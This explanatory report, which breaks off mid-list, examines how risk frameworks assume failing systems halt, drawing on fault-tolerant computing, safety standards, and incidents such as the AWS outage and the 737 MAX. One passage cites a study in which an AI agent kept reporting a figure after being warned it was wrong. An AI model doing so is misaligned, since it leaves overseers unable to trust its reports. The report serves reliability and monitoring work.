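# Fail-stop and fail-active assumptions in AI risk and continuity frameworks

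## What it means to fail by stopping or by acting wrongly

Risk and continuity frameworks are the rules and plans organisations use to prepare for the failure of systems they depend on. A fail-stop assumption is the expectation that a failing system will halt, so that people notice the failure and a backup can take over. Plenty of equipment does fail this way, such as a server that loses power and stops responding. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose steps and carries them out through tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. It can crash too, but it can also go wrong and keep operating, in which case a backup that waits for it to stop will never start.

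In a hypothetical company, an agent pays suppliers' invoices. The agent's process runs out of memory and crashes, so payments stop. Within half a minute, a monitoring program alerts an engineer and a standby copy of the agent takes over the queue. Some suppliers get their money two hours late.

Suppose instead that the agent is running well, but someone has reorganised the supplier database and the bank details have slipped down by one row. The agent pays each invoice into the account of the previous supplier on the list. The bank accepts the transfers because the accounts exist. The agent marks every invoice as paid and sends the finance team a daily summary with no exceptions. Eleven days later, a supplier rings to ask where its money is.

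The crash caused a delay that ended when the standby started. The wrong payments cost the company more money with every invoice, and the standby would not have helped because it reads the same database.

### Fault, error and failure

In the standard terminology of dependable computing, given in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, or judged cause, of the error.

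In the case of the wrong payments, the fault is the slipped row. It stays dormant until the agent looks up a supplier and loads a wrong account number into its working data. That number is the error. The failure occurs only when the transfer goes out; if somebody had cancelled the invoice first, the error would not have caused a failure. The company's ledger then takes in the agent's false record of a paid invoice. For the ledger, that record is an external fault, which can start a new chain of errors.

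Avizienis and colleagues define an outage as any period when a system delivers incorrect service, including no service at all. By that definition, the payments agent had an eleven-day outage even though it ran the whole time. Avizienis and colleagues also allow that a system can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification was wrong. People must then judge whether a failure has happened, and they may recognise it only by its consequences. This is awkward for agents, whose specification may be a few paragraphs of ordinary English.

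### Names for the ways of failing

A fail-stop system halts on an internal fault before any wrong result becomes visible, and others can tell that it has halted. Both conditions matter, though fault-tolerant computing has a stricter formal definition. Avizienis and colleagues apply the term to systems whose failures are halts "to an acceptable extent". Calling a system fail-stop is a claim that its designers arranged for it to fail this way, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence.

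A fail-silent system delivers either correct output or none. Others may be unable to tell whether it has failed or is idle, whereas a fail-stop system's failure is guaranteed to be detectable.

In the 2004 taxonomy, "silent failure" means that output stops, but recent writers on AI agents use the phrase for wrong output that arrives with no error message. In this report, a silent failure is any failure, whether by stopping or by acting wrongly, whose error signal never reaches a person who could act on it.

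A fail-operational system still completes its task correctly after a fault, usually by using spare channels. The US Federal Aviation Administration circular *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* defines it as a system that can complete the specified phases of an operation after any single component fails, once the aircraft has passed a point set by the safety analysis. The same circular defines a fail-passive system as one whose failure causes no significant deviation of flight path or attitude. The fail-operational label holds only for a stated number of faults. *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's requirements for landing in poor visibility, requires a fail-operational system to work as a fail-passive one after a first failure that removes its fail-operational capability.

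Fail-active here describes a system that keeps acting after it has failed, so that its actions are wrong. The word also has an older, nearly opposite sense. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) trace one version of it to Möller and Hansson, who note that some authors call a system fail-active if it remains partially operational after a fault. Pilots use the word even more favorably. In a forum thread that Spooky 2 (2010) opened as *CATlll "Fail Passive" approach*, another contributor explains that a fail-active system allows the crew to continue the approach after a single failure, which is close to the FAA's meaning of fail-operational. A forum post is weak evidence, and the FAA circular's glossary has no entry for fail-active, but a reviewer who finds the word in a document that draws on aviation usage should probably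 read it as describing a strength.

Spaceflight has better-established terms for the bad sense. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommended practices from NASA, distinguishes loss of a function, meaning its unexpected absence, from malfunction, meaning arbitrarily incorrect or untimely performance, including unrequested activation. For data, it distinguishes missing output from undetectably incorrect output. It groups detectably incorrect output with missing output because the recipient can ignore it. The same wrong payment instruction is therefore a much milder failure if the bank can see that it is wrong. A good deal of safety engineering consists of turning wrong output into missing output in this way, but a system that withholds every doubtful result will more often deliver nothing.

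After a Byzantine fault, a component may behave in any way, including sending different information to different observers. The payments agent would show such a fault if it sent the bank an order for £40,000 and the ledger an entry for £4,000. Hodson and colleagues, like Avizienis and colleagues, reserve the term for this inconsistency between observers, and they note that some designers use it for any arbitrary or erroneous output. A product sold as "Byzantine fault tolerant" may therefore handle only disagreement among several copies of a program, which doesn't help when every copy selects the same wrong account.

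### Whether it stopped, and whether anyone noticed

People often confuse whether a system has stopped with whether its failure has been signalled. This does little harm with machines that halt, because the halt itself alerts anyone relying on them. When a system keeps acting, the signal has to come from a person or a check with independent knowledge of what the right action was. Avizienis and colleagues classify failures separately by whether the service halted or continued erratically, and by whether a detecting mechanism raised a warning. That mechanism can also fail, by giving a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service.

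All four combinations can befall the payments agent.

| | Someone able to act noticed | Nobody able to act noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | The process crashes, the monitor raises an alarm and the standby takes over. | The agent's bank credential expires on a Friday evening and payments cease. The alarm goes to the mailbox of an engineer who left in the spring. |
| The agent kept acting | The agent begins to pay invoices twice. A clerk sees the first duplicate on the bank's screen and suspends the agent's access. | The agent pays the wrong suppliers for eleven days and marks each invoice as paid. |

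Both cases in the right-hand column are silent failures. The expired credential set off an alarm, but the alarm reached nobody who could act. The stop was not a fail-stop in the full sense because others could not tell it had happened. A warning that goes only to the agent may be no more effective. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports experiments in which a consistency check warned an agent that a tool's result had failed. The agent still reported the bad figure in 64.4% of the warned runs.

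The table also omits detection latency, the time between the first wrong action and when someone able to act learns of it. This is a few minutes for the duplicate payment and eleven days for the wrong accounts. A failure in the right-hand column moves to the left-hand column when it is detected, and most of the damage depends on how late that happens.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

The most common way to detect that a system has stopped is a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running. Suppose the payments agent's process sends a short message every ten seconds, and a monitor on another machine records when each one arrives. If thirty seconds pass after the last message, the monitor declares the agent dead and starts the standby. Without network delay, the monitor detects a crash twenty to thirty seconds after it happens, depending on how recently the agent sent a heartbeat. A shorter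 limit gives faster detection but more false alarms, because the monitor cannot distinguish a dead process from a slow one or a broken network link. A false alarm can itself cause harm if the standby starts while the original is still paying invoices.

A watchdog timer does a similar job inside one machine. A counter, usually in hardware, runs down, and the program must reset it before it reaches zero. A program stuck in a loop never gets to the instruction that resets the counter, so the counter reaches zero and restarts the machine.

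Neither mechanism checks whether the work is correct. The heartbeat message is the same whether the last payment went to the right account or the wrong one, and the code that sends it is not connected to the code that chose the account. During its eleven days of errors, the payments agent would have sent about 95,000 heartbeats, all on time. Heartbeats can even fail to reveal a stop if a side process keeps sending them after the main task has hung.

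Engineers can build more thorough health checks that, for example, query the database or run a trial transaction, but these detect only the problems somebody thought to check for. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant agent system with roughly 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic governance checks. The tests and checks kept passing during most of its silent failures, and people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of them. The study covers only one system, and its count omits failures that nobody caught. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem in a broader sample, with 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs across seven agent frameworks, where passing tests hid security omissions. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that links applications to AI models,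 ranks failures that corrupt a system's state while it reports perfect health as the most dangerous kind. That ranking rests on argument and two catalogued examples, not a measured rate, though the mechanism is plausible.

### Five questions for any framework

A reviewer can use five questions to determine which kind of failure a framework provides for. The payments agent example shows why the answers differ.

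- What event starts the response? If it is an interruption of service, the crash qualifies and the wrong payments do not. Nothing was interrupted.
- What signal reveals the event? A missed heartbeat reveals the crash. Only a comparison with something outside the agent, such as the suppliers' own records of what they received, reveals the wrong payments.
- What quantity does the framework keep within limits? For a crash it is usually time without service. For wrong action it would have to be something like the amount of money misdirected, or the number of actions taken before anyone can intervene.
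- What state counts as safe? Standstill is the natural answer, and it does end the misdirected payments. It does not bring back those already made, and it leaves honest suppliers unpaid.
- What counts as recovered? A recovery time objective is the target time within which an interrupted service must be running again. The agent that paid the wrong accounts met any such target without effort, having never stopped. Its owners have recovered when they have found each wrong payment, got back what they can and paid the right suppliers.

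A framework may treat failure only as stopping in one answer and define it more broadly in another. For example, a rule might define an incident broadly enough to include corrupted data but set its only numerical limit in hours of downtime. Such a result is worth recording as mixed, because people will test against the limit.

Some frameworks cover wrong action as well as stopping, so the claim that frameworks assume stopping needs to be checked document by document. The 2004 taxonomy lists erratic service as well as halted service, and Hodson and colleagues require designers to analyse both malfunction and loss for every function of a crewed spacecraft. Their worked example is a malfunction of attitude control during docking, which can end in a collision with less than a minute's notice. Yet they also complain that designers may analyse a system only under benign assumptions such as loss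 of function, although more dangerous failures have occurred in practice. People applying a framework can assume stopping even if its text does not, so a reviewer has to read the text and then look at what the organisation measures and rehearses.

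## Finding the assumption in fault-tolerant computing

Fault-tolerant computing is the branch of engineering that builds dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. Its literature defines the fail-stop assumption precisely, and one of the people who defined it also warned that real machines do not satisfy it.

### Fail-stop processors

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed a way of designing systems around fail-stop processors. A year later, Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, gave the formal definition as three properties:

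- Halt on failure: the processor halts instead of making a wrong change of state that other processors could see.
- Failure status: any processor can detect that another has failed and has therefore halted.
- Stable storage: part of the processor's storage survives every failure, and other processors can always read it. The rest disappears.

Recovery needs all three properties. The halt keeps wrong data from spreading, the failure status triggers a spare, and the spare resumes from the state in stable storage. The payments agent's crash came close to this pattern, since the process stopped, a monitor detected the failure and the queue of invoices survived. When the agent paid the wrong accounts, it did not halt, so the other two properties were of no use. Its status stayed at "running", and its storage preserved a false record of every payment.

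In 1984, Schneider judged, without a count, that most protocols for fault-tolerant systems assumed fail-stop processors or an equivalent. He knew of only three works that did not. But real processors had none of the three properties, and most were "not even good approximations".

Some of those protocols used timeouts in place of the failure status property. Schneider pointed out that this works only if the processors' clocks agree. Otherwise two processors may disagree about whether a third has halted, which can be disastrous if the third is still running.

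### What it takes to build one

Schneider then showed how to make a group of ordinary processors behave like one fail-stop processor, provided that no more than *k* of them fail.

1. *k* + 1 processors each run a copy of the program. Another 2*k* + 1 processors each hold a copy of the stable storage.
2. When the program has a result to record, every copy sends a write request to all the storage processors. An agreement protocol gives every working storage processor the same set of requests, even if a faulty program copy sends out conflicting ones.
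3. Each storage processor waits long enough for the requests to arrive and compares them. If there is exactly one from each program copy and all are identical, it performs the write.
4. If a request is missing or different, the storage processor marks the whole group as failed and sends a halt message to every program copy. A copy halts when it has received that message from *k* + 1 storage processors, so *k* faulty ones cannot halt it by themselves.
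5. Other machines read the failure mark and the last agreed data from the storage processors, and take over the work.

With at most *k* failures, at least one of the *k* + 1 program copies is sound, so a wrong result always produces a disagreement. The storage must supply the right value as well as reveal a wrong one, so a majority of its copies must be sound, which requires 2*k* + 1 copies. Tolerating one fault therefore takes two program processors and three storage processors, or five in total. The published text gives the general total as 3*k* + 1, but the correct sum is 3*k* + 2.

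The design needs a lot of hardware because any disagreement halts the sound program copies along with the faulty one, and an application then needs spare groups to take over. Sharing the storage processors among groups reduces the total. By Schneider's formulas, ten programs that must survive one fault need 25 processors if all the groups share three storage processors, compared with 30 if three processors run each program and vote on its output. Schneider still thought the design might be too expensive for all but the most demanding uses.

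It also assumes that the program copies fail independently because they run on different processors. That assumption is reasonable for a broken circuit, but not for a bug or an input that every copy shares, such as the payments agent's slipped database. When a supplier describes a system as fail-stop, a reviewer should ask how many faults it tolerates, what compares the copies, and what the copies have in common.

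### Fail-fast modules

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes a cheaper approach from Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines. The designer divides the system into modules and makes each one fail-fast, meaning it either works properly or stops. A module signals its own failure or sends regular "I AM ALIVE" heartbeats, and a spare takes over from a failed module within seconds.

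Fail-fast modules greatly reduce the hardware needed for fault tolerance. In an early analysis by the mathematician John von Neumann, a system needed 20,000-fold redundancy to get a century between failures. Gray credited modularity for the reduction to twofold redundancy, because fail-fast modules keep a fault from spreading.

Because sending messages does not make software fail-fast, Gray's programmers had to check every input, intermediate result, output and data structure, and stop the program at any error.

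Gray also distinguished availability, which is doing the right thing within the specified response time, from reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing. The payments agent failed at both, but a service report would still show 100% availability if it counted only the hours without a response as downtime.

Gray's evidence came from failures reported over seven months on more than 2,000 Tandem systems. Excluding early faults in new products, administration accounted for 42% of the failures, software for 25% and hardware for 18%. Gray concluded that hardware fault tolerance works. The figures support that conclusion for outages, but they could not include wrong results that nobody noticed.

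Gray's evidence on restarting has a similar limit. In the error logs of several dozen systems, only one of 132 software faults recurred when a second process retried the operation. But a fail-fast process had already detected every fault in that sample, and repeated retries would not have corrected the slipped row.

### The disc calculation

Gray's example of a successful design is a pair of discs that store the same information. Each disc averages 10,000 hours between faults, and repair takes 24 hours. If a faulty disc always stops, the pair fails only when the other disc breaks down during the repair. Gray estimated the average time to this double fault at over 1,000 years, and reported a measured figure of more than 5 million hours, or about 570 years.

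The following calculation is this report's own. The two discs together have a fault every 5,000 hours. The chance that the surviving disc fails in the next 24 hours is 24 in 10,000, or about 1 in 417. Multiplying 5,000 hours by 417 gives about 2.08 million hours, so the pair loses data about every 240 years. This interval is well below Gray's figure but still impressive for discs that each fail about once a year.

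Now suppose that 1% of faults leave the disc running and returning wrong data without an error message. The pair has one such fault every 500,000 hours, so the first wrong answer comes after about 57 years. At 10%, it comes after less than six years. The other disc still holds the right data, but no error prompts the system to read it.

Faster repair does not make wrong answers less frequent. Cutting the repair time to one hour raises the 240 years to about 5,700 but leaves the 57 years unchanged, because a wrong answer does not require a second fault. Even with a 24-hour repair, wrong answers are more frequent than data loss once about 0.24% of faults are silent. The calculation assumes that the discs fail independently and that someone soon reads the bad data. Reading both discs every time would expose the disagreement, but the system would also need a checksum or a third copy to tell which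 disc was right.

Discs do return wrong data. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million drives by the storage company NetApp, which recorded more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. The disc controllers missed 30,000 of these, which were found only when a background process re-read the discs. These figures don't give the share of all disc faults that are silent, so they can't replace the 1% or 10% above, but they show that the share is not zero.

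### Designs that do not wait for a halt

Some engineers had dropped the assumption before Schneider defined it. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the design of a computer for airliners whose safety would depend on continuous computer control. The approach "makes no assumptions about failure modes" and distinguishes only between failed and working units.

In SIFT, several processors run each critical task, and any processor that needs the result reads all the copies and takes the majority, typically two out of three. A processor can read the others' memories but can write only to its own, so a faulty one cannot overwrite good data elsewhere. The system records each disagreement, identifies the faulty unit and moves its tasks to other processors. Timeouts deal with units that stop responding. SIFT therefore handles both stopping and wrong output while keeping the aircraft's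 controls working, whereas halting the computer would disable them.

Voting among identical programs offers no protection against a bug in the program. Wensley and colleagues planned to deal with that by proving the software correct, an option that hardly exists for an agent with instructions in ordinary English. (Voting among AI models raises its own question of whether the models make the same mistakes.)

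The processors also had to keep their clocks synchronized, and three clocks were too few to guarantee this if one was faulty. Suppose each clock regularly resets itself to the middle of three values, its own and the two it receives from the others. Clock A is at 100 and clock B is at 102, while the faulty clock C sends 98 to A and 104 to B. A gets 98, 100 and 102, and B gets 100, 102 and 104, so each keeps its own value. If this continues, the two good clocks never adjust toward each other and slowly drift apart. Wensley and colleagues reported a proof that no method can solve this for three clocks if the faulty one may behave arbitrarily. Their own method needed four clocks to survive one fault.

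*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the general result, using the example of generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A system therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London describe an example with a commander and two lieutenants. The commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander sent conflicting orders, the first lieutenant may attack while a loyal colleague retreats. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which is true.

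Schneider gives 3*k* + 1 processors for a voting system that tolerates *k* faults, or 2*k* + 1 if receivers can authenticate who sent each message. In both cases, the processors can agree on a false value, just as everyone can agree on a bad order if the commander sends them all the same one.

### Gray failure

A heartbeat monitor is one kind of failure detector, which *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes as designed to identify process crashes. In 2017, Huang and colleagues called it "gray failure" when a component deteriorates while failure detectors report it as healthy.

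According to Wu's summary, they considered this the failure mode behind most cloud incidents. They defined it by differential observability, a difference between how well the system works for the application and what the observer detects. For example, a server's failing disc may cause customers' transfers to time out while the server still answers the monitor's test message in a millisecond.

Gray failure is broader than wrong action, since it includes components that are merely slow. It removes the failure status property. The practical remedy is to measure what the application's users experience, for instance by counting completed transfers as well as answered test messages. That would detect the slow server but not the misdirected payments, which all completed. Wu says that readers of this literature will find two of the five classes in the agent study familiar and one unfamiliar.

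*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) examines existing remedies and makes the limited criticism that each relies at some point on inferring a component's failure from silence, elapsed time, a probe or the expectation that copies will eventually agree. Until that inference is complete, some observer has an out-of-date picture. The paper expressly does not claim that these mechanisms are inadequate, and several work very well.

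### Processors that miscalculate

Data now support Schneider's complaint about real processors. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result but the program finishes normally with no error message. Engineers at Google and Meta both published accounts of it in 2021. The Meta team tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

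Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report later data from Google in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They write that large data-centre systems are often designed on the assumption that any hardware error will immediately stop the software, and that this assumption no longer holds. They estimate that about 1,000 chips per million can silently corrupt data. In tests of known defective processors, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every seven weeks for each chip. Checks inserted into AI training jobs on defective accelerators gave a similar rate.

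For one widely deployed server platform, the Google team also recorded how it found the defective machines. Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed.

| How Google found the machine | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% |
| Tests during idle time or maintenance | 29% |
| Analysis of suspicious events and known warning signs | 49% |
| Checks built into critical software services | 10% |

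Most of these machines had therefore done real work before anyone identified them as defective. Restarting them would not have fixed them, because the defects are physical and the errors recur.

Corruptions can take months to detect. Meta's *Silent errors* (2022) compares short tests that run alongside normal work with longer tests run during maintenance. Within 15 days, the short tests found 70% of the corruptions that maintenance testing might take about six months to find. Only maintenance testing could find the remaining 30%.

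In AI training, an invisible error can be worse for the owner than a visible stop. Meta (2025) explains that a visible fault halts the cluster of machines, and engineers then replace the faulty part and resume from a saved copy. A silent fault can instead feed slightly wrong numbers into the calculation that adjusts the model. The other machines use those numbers, and training seems to advance without the model improving. The effects can take weeks or months to appear.

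*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the error stays hidden. Its detector, Aegis, monitored 35 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time at ByteDance and found 18 incidents, only three of which had shown up as training failures. On eight machines with known faults, the vendor's diagnostic tests caught two and Aegis caught all eight. This comparison puts the vendor's tests at a disadvantage because the machines had already passed similar screening, and other work puts the detection rate of such tests at about 70%. One faulty GPU passed every offline test after a reboot and corrupted data again a month later.

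Aegis added only 0.86% overhead to the training jobs. It compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice, uses checksums on others, and repeats suspicious ones when the hardware would otherwise be idle. This works because the same calculation on the same input should give an identical result. An agent that may reasonably choose different steps on each run provides no such result to compare against.

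### The AWS outage of October 2025

A wrong action inside a system can look from outside as if the system had simply stopped. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in its Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. Users lost access to ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat and Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

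AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the event to the automation that maintains DNS records, the directory entries that tell computers which network address to contact. One program produces plans for these records, and three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply them. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force but was then unusually delayed, and meanwhile another Enactor applied a much newer plan. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other Enactor's clean-up routine then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to intervene.

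AWS ran three Enactors so that work could continue if one had trouble, which is sensible protection against a stop. But each extra Enactor was also another program that could change the live record, and the failure happened because two of them acted at once.

A company that lost its database that night would correctly record an outage. An incident register full of outages is therefore poor evidence that the underlying components fail by stopping.

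The AWS Support Center is a clearer example of the assumption. It switched to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass an account-data subsystem if that subsystem returned unsuccessful responses. The subsystem returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass did not operate, and legitimate customers could not open or view support cases for almost three hours.

Later that morning, the health checks themselves caused damage. New servers entered service before their network settings had reached them, so checks failed on healthy load-balancing nodes. The automation took the nodes out of service, restored them when the next check passed, and then removed them again. Some customers lost capacity until engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m.

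AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide and said that, before turning it back on, it would add protections against applying incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover. Such a limit reduces the damage even before anyone knows the health checks are wrong.

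## Finding the assumption in safety standards

Machinery can injure someone by moving at the wrong moment as well as by failing to move, so safety engineers have long counted wrong action as a failure. Their usual remedy is to put the equipment in a safe state, often standstill or power off, in which they assume it will do no harm. This suits a press or a boiler better than an aircraft in flight. A reviewer of a safety standard is therefore more likely to find the assumption that stopping a system is safe than the assumption that a failing system stops.

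IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. It defines a safety function as one intended to "achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. An engineer applying the standard therefore has to decide what the safe state is.

The standard provides for a protective function separate from the ordinary controller, and so does not rely on the controller to stop when it goes wrong. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes this function as a chain of sensors, a logic unit and final elements such as valves. In one example, a vessel separates gas from liquid, and a control valve on its outlet closes by mistake. Pressure builds up and could burst the vessel, so a protective function closes the inlet. If that function has its own pressure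 sensor, it works even while the controller reports no fault. This is a sound way to handle a controller that acts wrongly, provided that a closed inlet is safe.

### Dangerous undetected failures

Protective functions can also fail, and IEC 61508 classifies these failures by their effect and by whether they are detected. A dangerous failure prevents the safety action, as when the inlet valve sticks open. A safe failure triggers the action when it isn't needed, as when the valve closes during normal operation and the plant loses production. Either kind is detected if it is apparent when it occurs or if automatic diagnostics find it, and undetected otherwise.

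A pressure transmitter reports pressure as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If a wire breaks, the current drops to zero, which is outside that range, so the logic unit can raise an alarm. If the transmitter sticks at a normal reading, the current stays within the range and looks valid. Because the protective function does nothing on most days, the fault may go unnoticed until the next scheduled test or emergency.

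Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic diagnostics detect. With 90% coverage, the diagnostics miss one dangerous failure in ten. Designers can also turn a dangerous failure into a safe one. For example, if a relay needs power to keep the plant running, a power cut shuts the plant down instead of disabling its protection.

### The failure-on-demand calculation

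For a single device that waits for an emergency, Lundteigen derives a simple approximation:

probability of failure on demand ≈ undetected dangerous failure rate × test interval / 2

We divide by two because a failure can occur at any point between tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. A device with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour has about one every 114 years. IEC 61508 groups the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each level allows a tenth of the failure probability of the level below.

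| Diagnostic coverage | Test interval | Probability of failure on demand | Falls in the range for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One year (8,760 hours) | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 90% | One year | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| None | One month (730 hours) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

With a yearly test and no diagnostics, the device fails in about one emergency in 230. Adding diagnostics with 90% coverage reduces that to one in 2,300, and monthly testing without diagnostics is slightly more reliable than that.

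The approximation assumes a constant failure rate, a test that finds every hidden failure, and quick repair of detected failures. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that include repair time. If every repair takes eight hours, the second result rises only from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Under the standard, a SIL requires a low enough probability of failure, tolerance of hardware faults, and measures against systematic failures. Systematic failures come from a mistake in design, software or procedure, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Manufacturers leave them out of their published failure rates, yet Lundteigen expects them to contribute most in practice. The payments agent's slipped row caused a systematic failure, since it affected every invoice.

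Parts of this scheme transfer well to AI agents. The test interval sets the detection latency. If the finance team reconciles its accounts once a month, a wrong payment stays hidden for about two weeks on average. Diagnostic coverage is harder to transfer because it is the detected share of a known total of failures. A heartbeat might detect every crash of the payments agent and none of its wrong payments, and combining those into one percentage requires knowing how often each occurs. A reviewer can't interpret a claim that an agent's monitoring has 95% coverage without knowing which failures make up the 100%.

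The formula also applies only to a function that waits for a demand. IEC 61508 limits the dangerous failures per hour of a function that operates continuously, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵, or about one in 11 years. Suppose an agent makes 50 payments an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If each wrong payment counted as a dangerous failure, the agent's failure rate would be 500 times that limit.

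An unneeded shutdown should be called a "safe failure" only if it does no harm. Lundteigen mentions the concern that unexpectedly stopping and restarting a large plant brings its own risks. Outside process plants, an unneeded safety action can kill people.

### Automatic landing and the pilot

An aircraft a few seconds from touchdown cannot stop in mid-air, so aviation rules specify what must happen after a failure and who must do it.

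When a fail-passive landing system fails, it keeps the aircraft on its path but does not complete the landing. According to *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, text from an airliner's crew manual, the pilot then takes control. The pilot must be ready to land by hand or climb away, with very little time to choose.

If a fail-operational system has a failure above the alert height, the crew discontinues the automatic landing. Below that height, they can let the system finish the landing while they monitor it. Older European rules quoted in the forum post *ALERT HEIGHT* normally set a maximum alert height of 90 metres (300 feet), roughly 25 seconds from touchdown at a typical rate of descent. EASA requires the probability of losing the whole system below the alert height to be "extremely remote", and requires special precautions against redundant subsystems disengaging at the same moment.

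Many suppliers of AI agents promise that the agent will hand over to a person when something goes wrong, which is closest to the fail-passive design. In the cockpit, the pilot who takes over is trained, already watching and seated at the controls. The handover also depends on the system detecting its own failure, which the payments agent never did. A plan that relies on a handover should therefore state who takes over, how quickly they must act, and what signal alerts them.

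### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots in a similar way. The aircraft had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing approaching a stall. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

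MCAS was still running, and its software was doing what Boeing had specified. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's hazard assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation and rated it "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating relied on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly with the controls and a known procedure.

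Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the nose-down movement, not the false sensor reading. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a vibrating control column and several other warnings, so the crews had to diagnose the problem amid conflicting signals. A reviewer who finds wrong action listed in a hazard assessment should therefore check what assumption about people's responses the severity rating is based on, and whether anybody tested that assumption under the conditions the fault creates.

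Switching MCAS off was not enough. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but the tail surface stayed where MCAS had moved it. At the speed they were flying, they could not bring it back by hand. After power returned, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much, so a detected sensor error stops MCAS instead of making it act wrongly. It also allows MCAS to act only once each time the sensors show a high angle, and keeps its force low enough for the pilots to overcome. Both restrictions limit the damage if the comparison misses an error.

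### Harm from a system with no fault

Functional safety traditionally deals with hazards that arise when something breaks or contains a mistake. But a car's camera can have no fault and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind, which arise from "functional insufficiencies", meaning an inadequate specification or performance that is not good enough for the situation. ISO (2022) treats these hazards separately from those caused by failures and expects a safe vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk from both.

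Under ISO 21448, engineers examine the situations in which a system will operate. They reduce the risk from situations known to cause harm and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. This search is never complete, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A company could use the same approach for an office agent. Suppose a supplier's February invoice includes the line "our bank details change in March", and the agent starts using the new account immediately. No component has failed, so a framework that begins with component failures may have no place to record the problem.

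An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how such an insufficiency can undermine the safe state. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to roughly 11 km/h (7 mph).

Cruise explained in its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator that the car's software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software therefore directed the car to pull over when it should have stayed still. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the accident.

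Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But it is safe only if the software correctly identifies what is around the car, and Cruise's software had just failed to do that. Whenever a system must act to reach its safe state, a reviewer should ask whether the action relies on the same information as the decision that failed.

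### Guidance for AI components

The main international guidance on AI in functional safety is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The British standards body BSI still listed it as current in August 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

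TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
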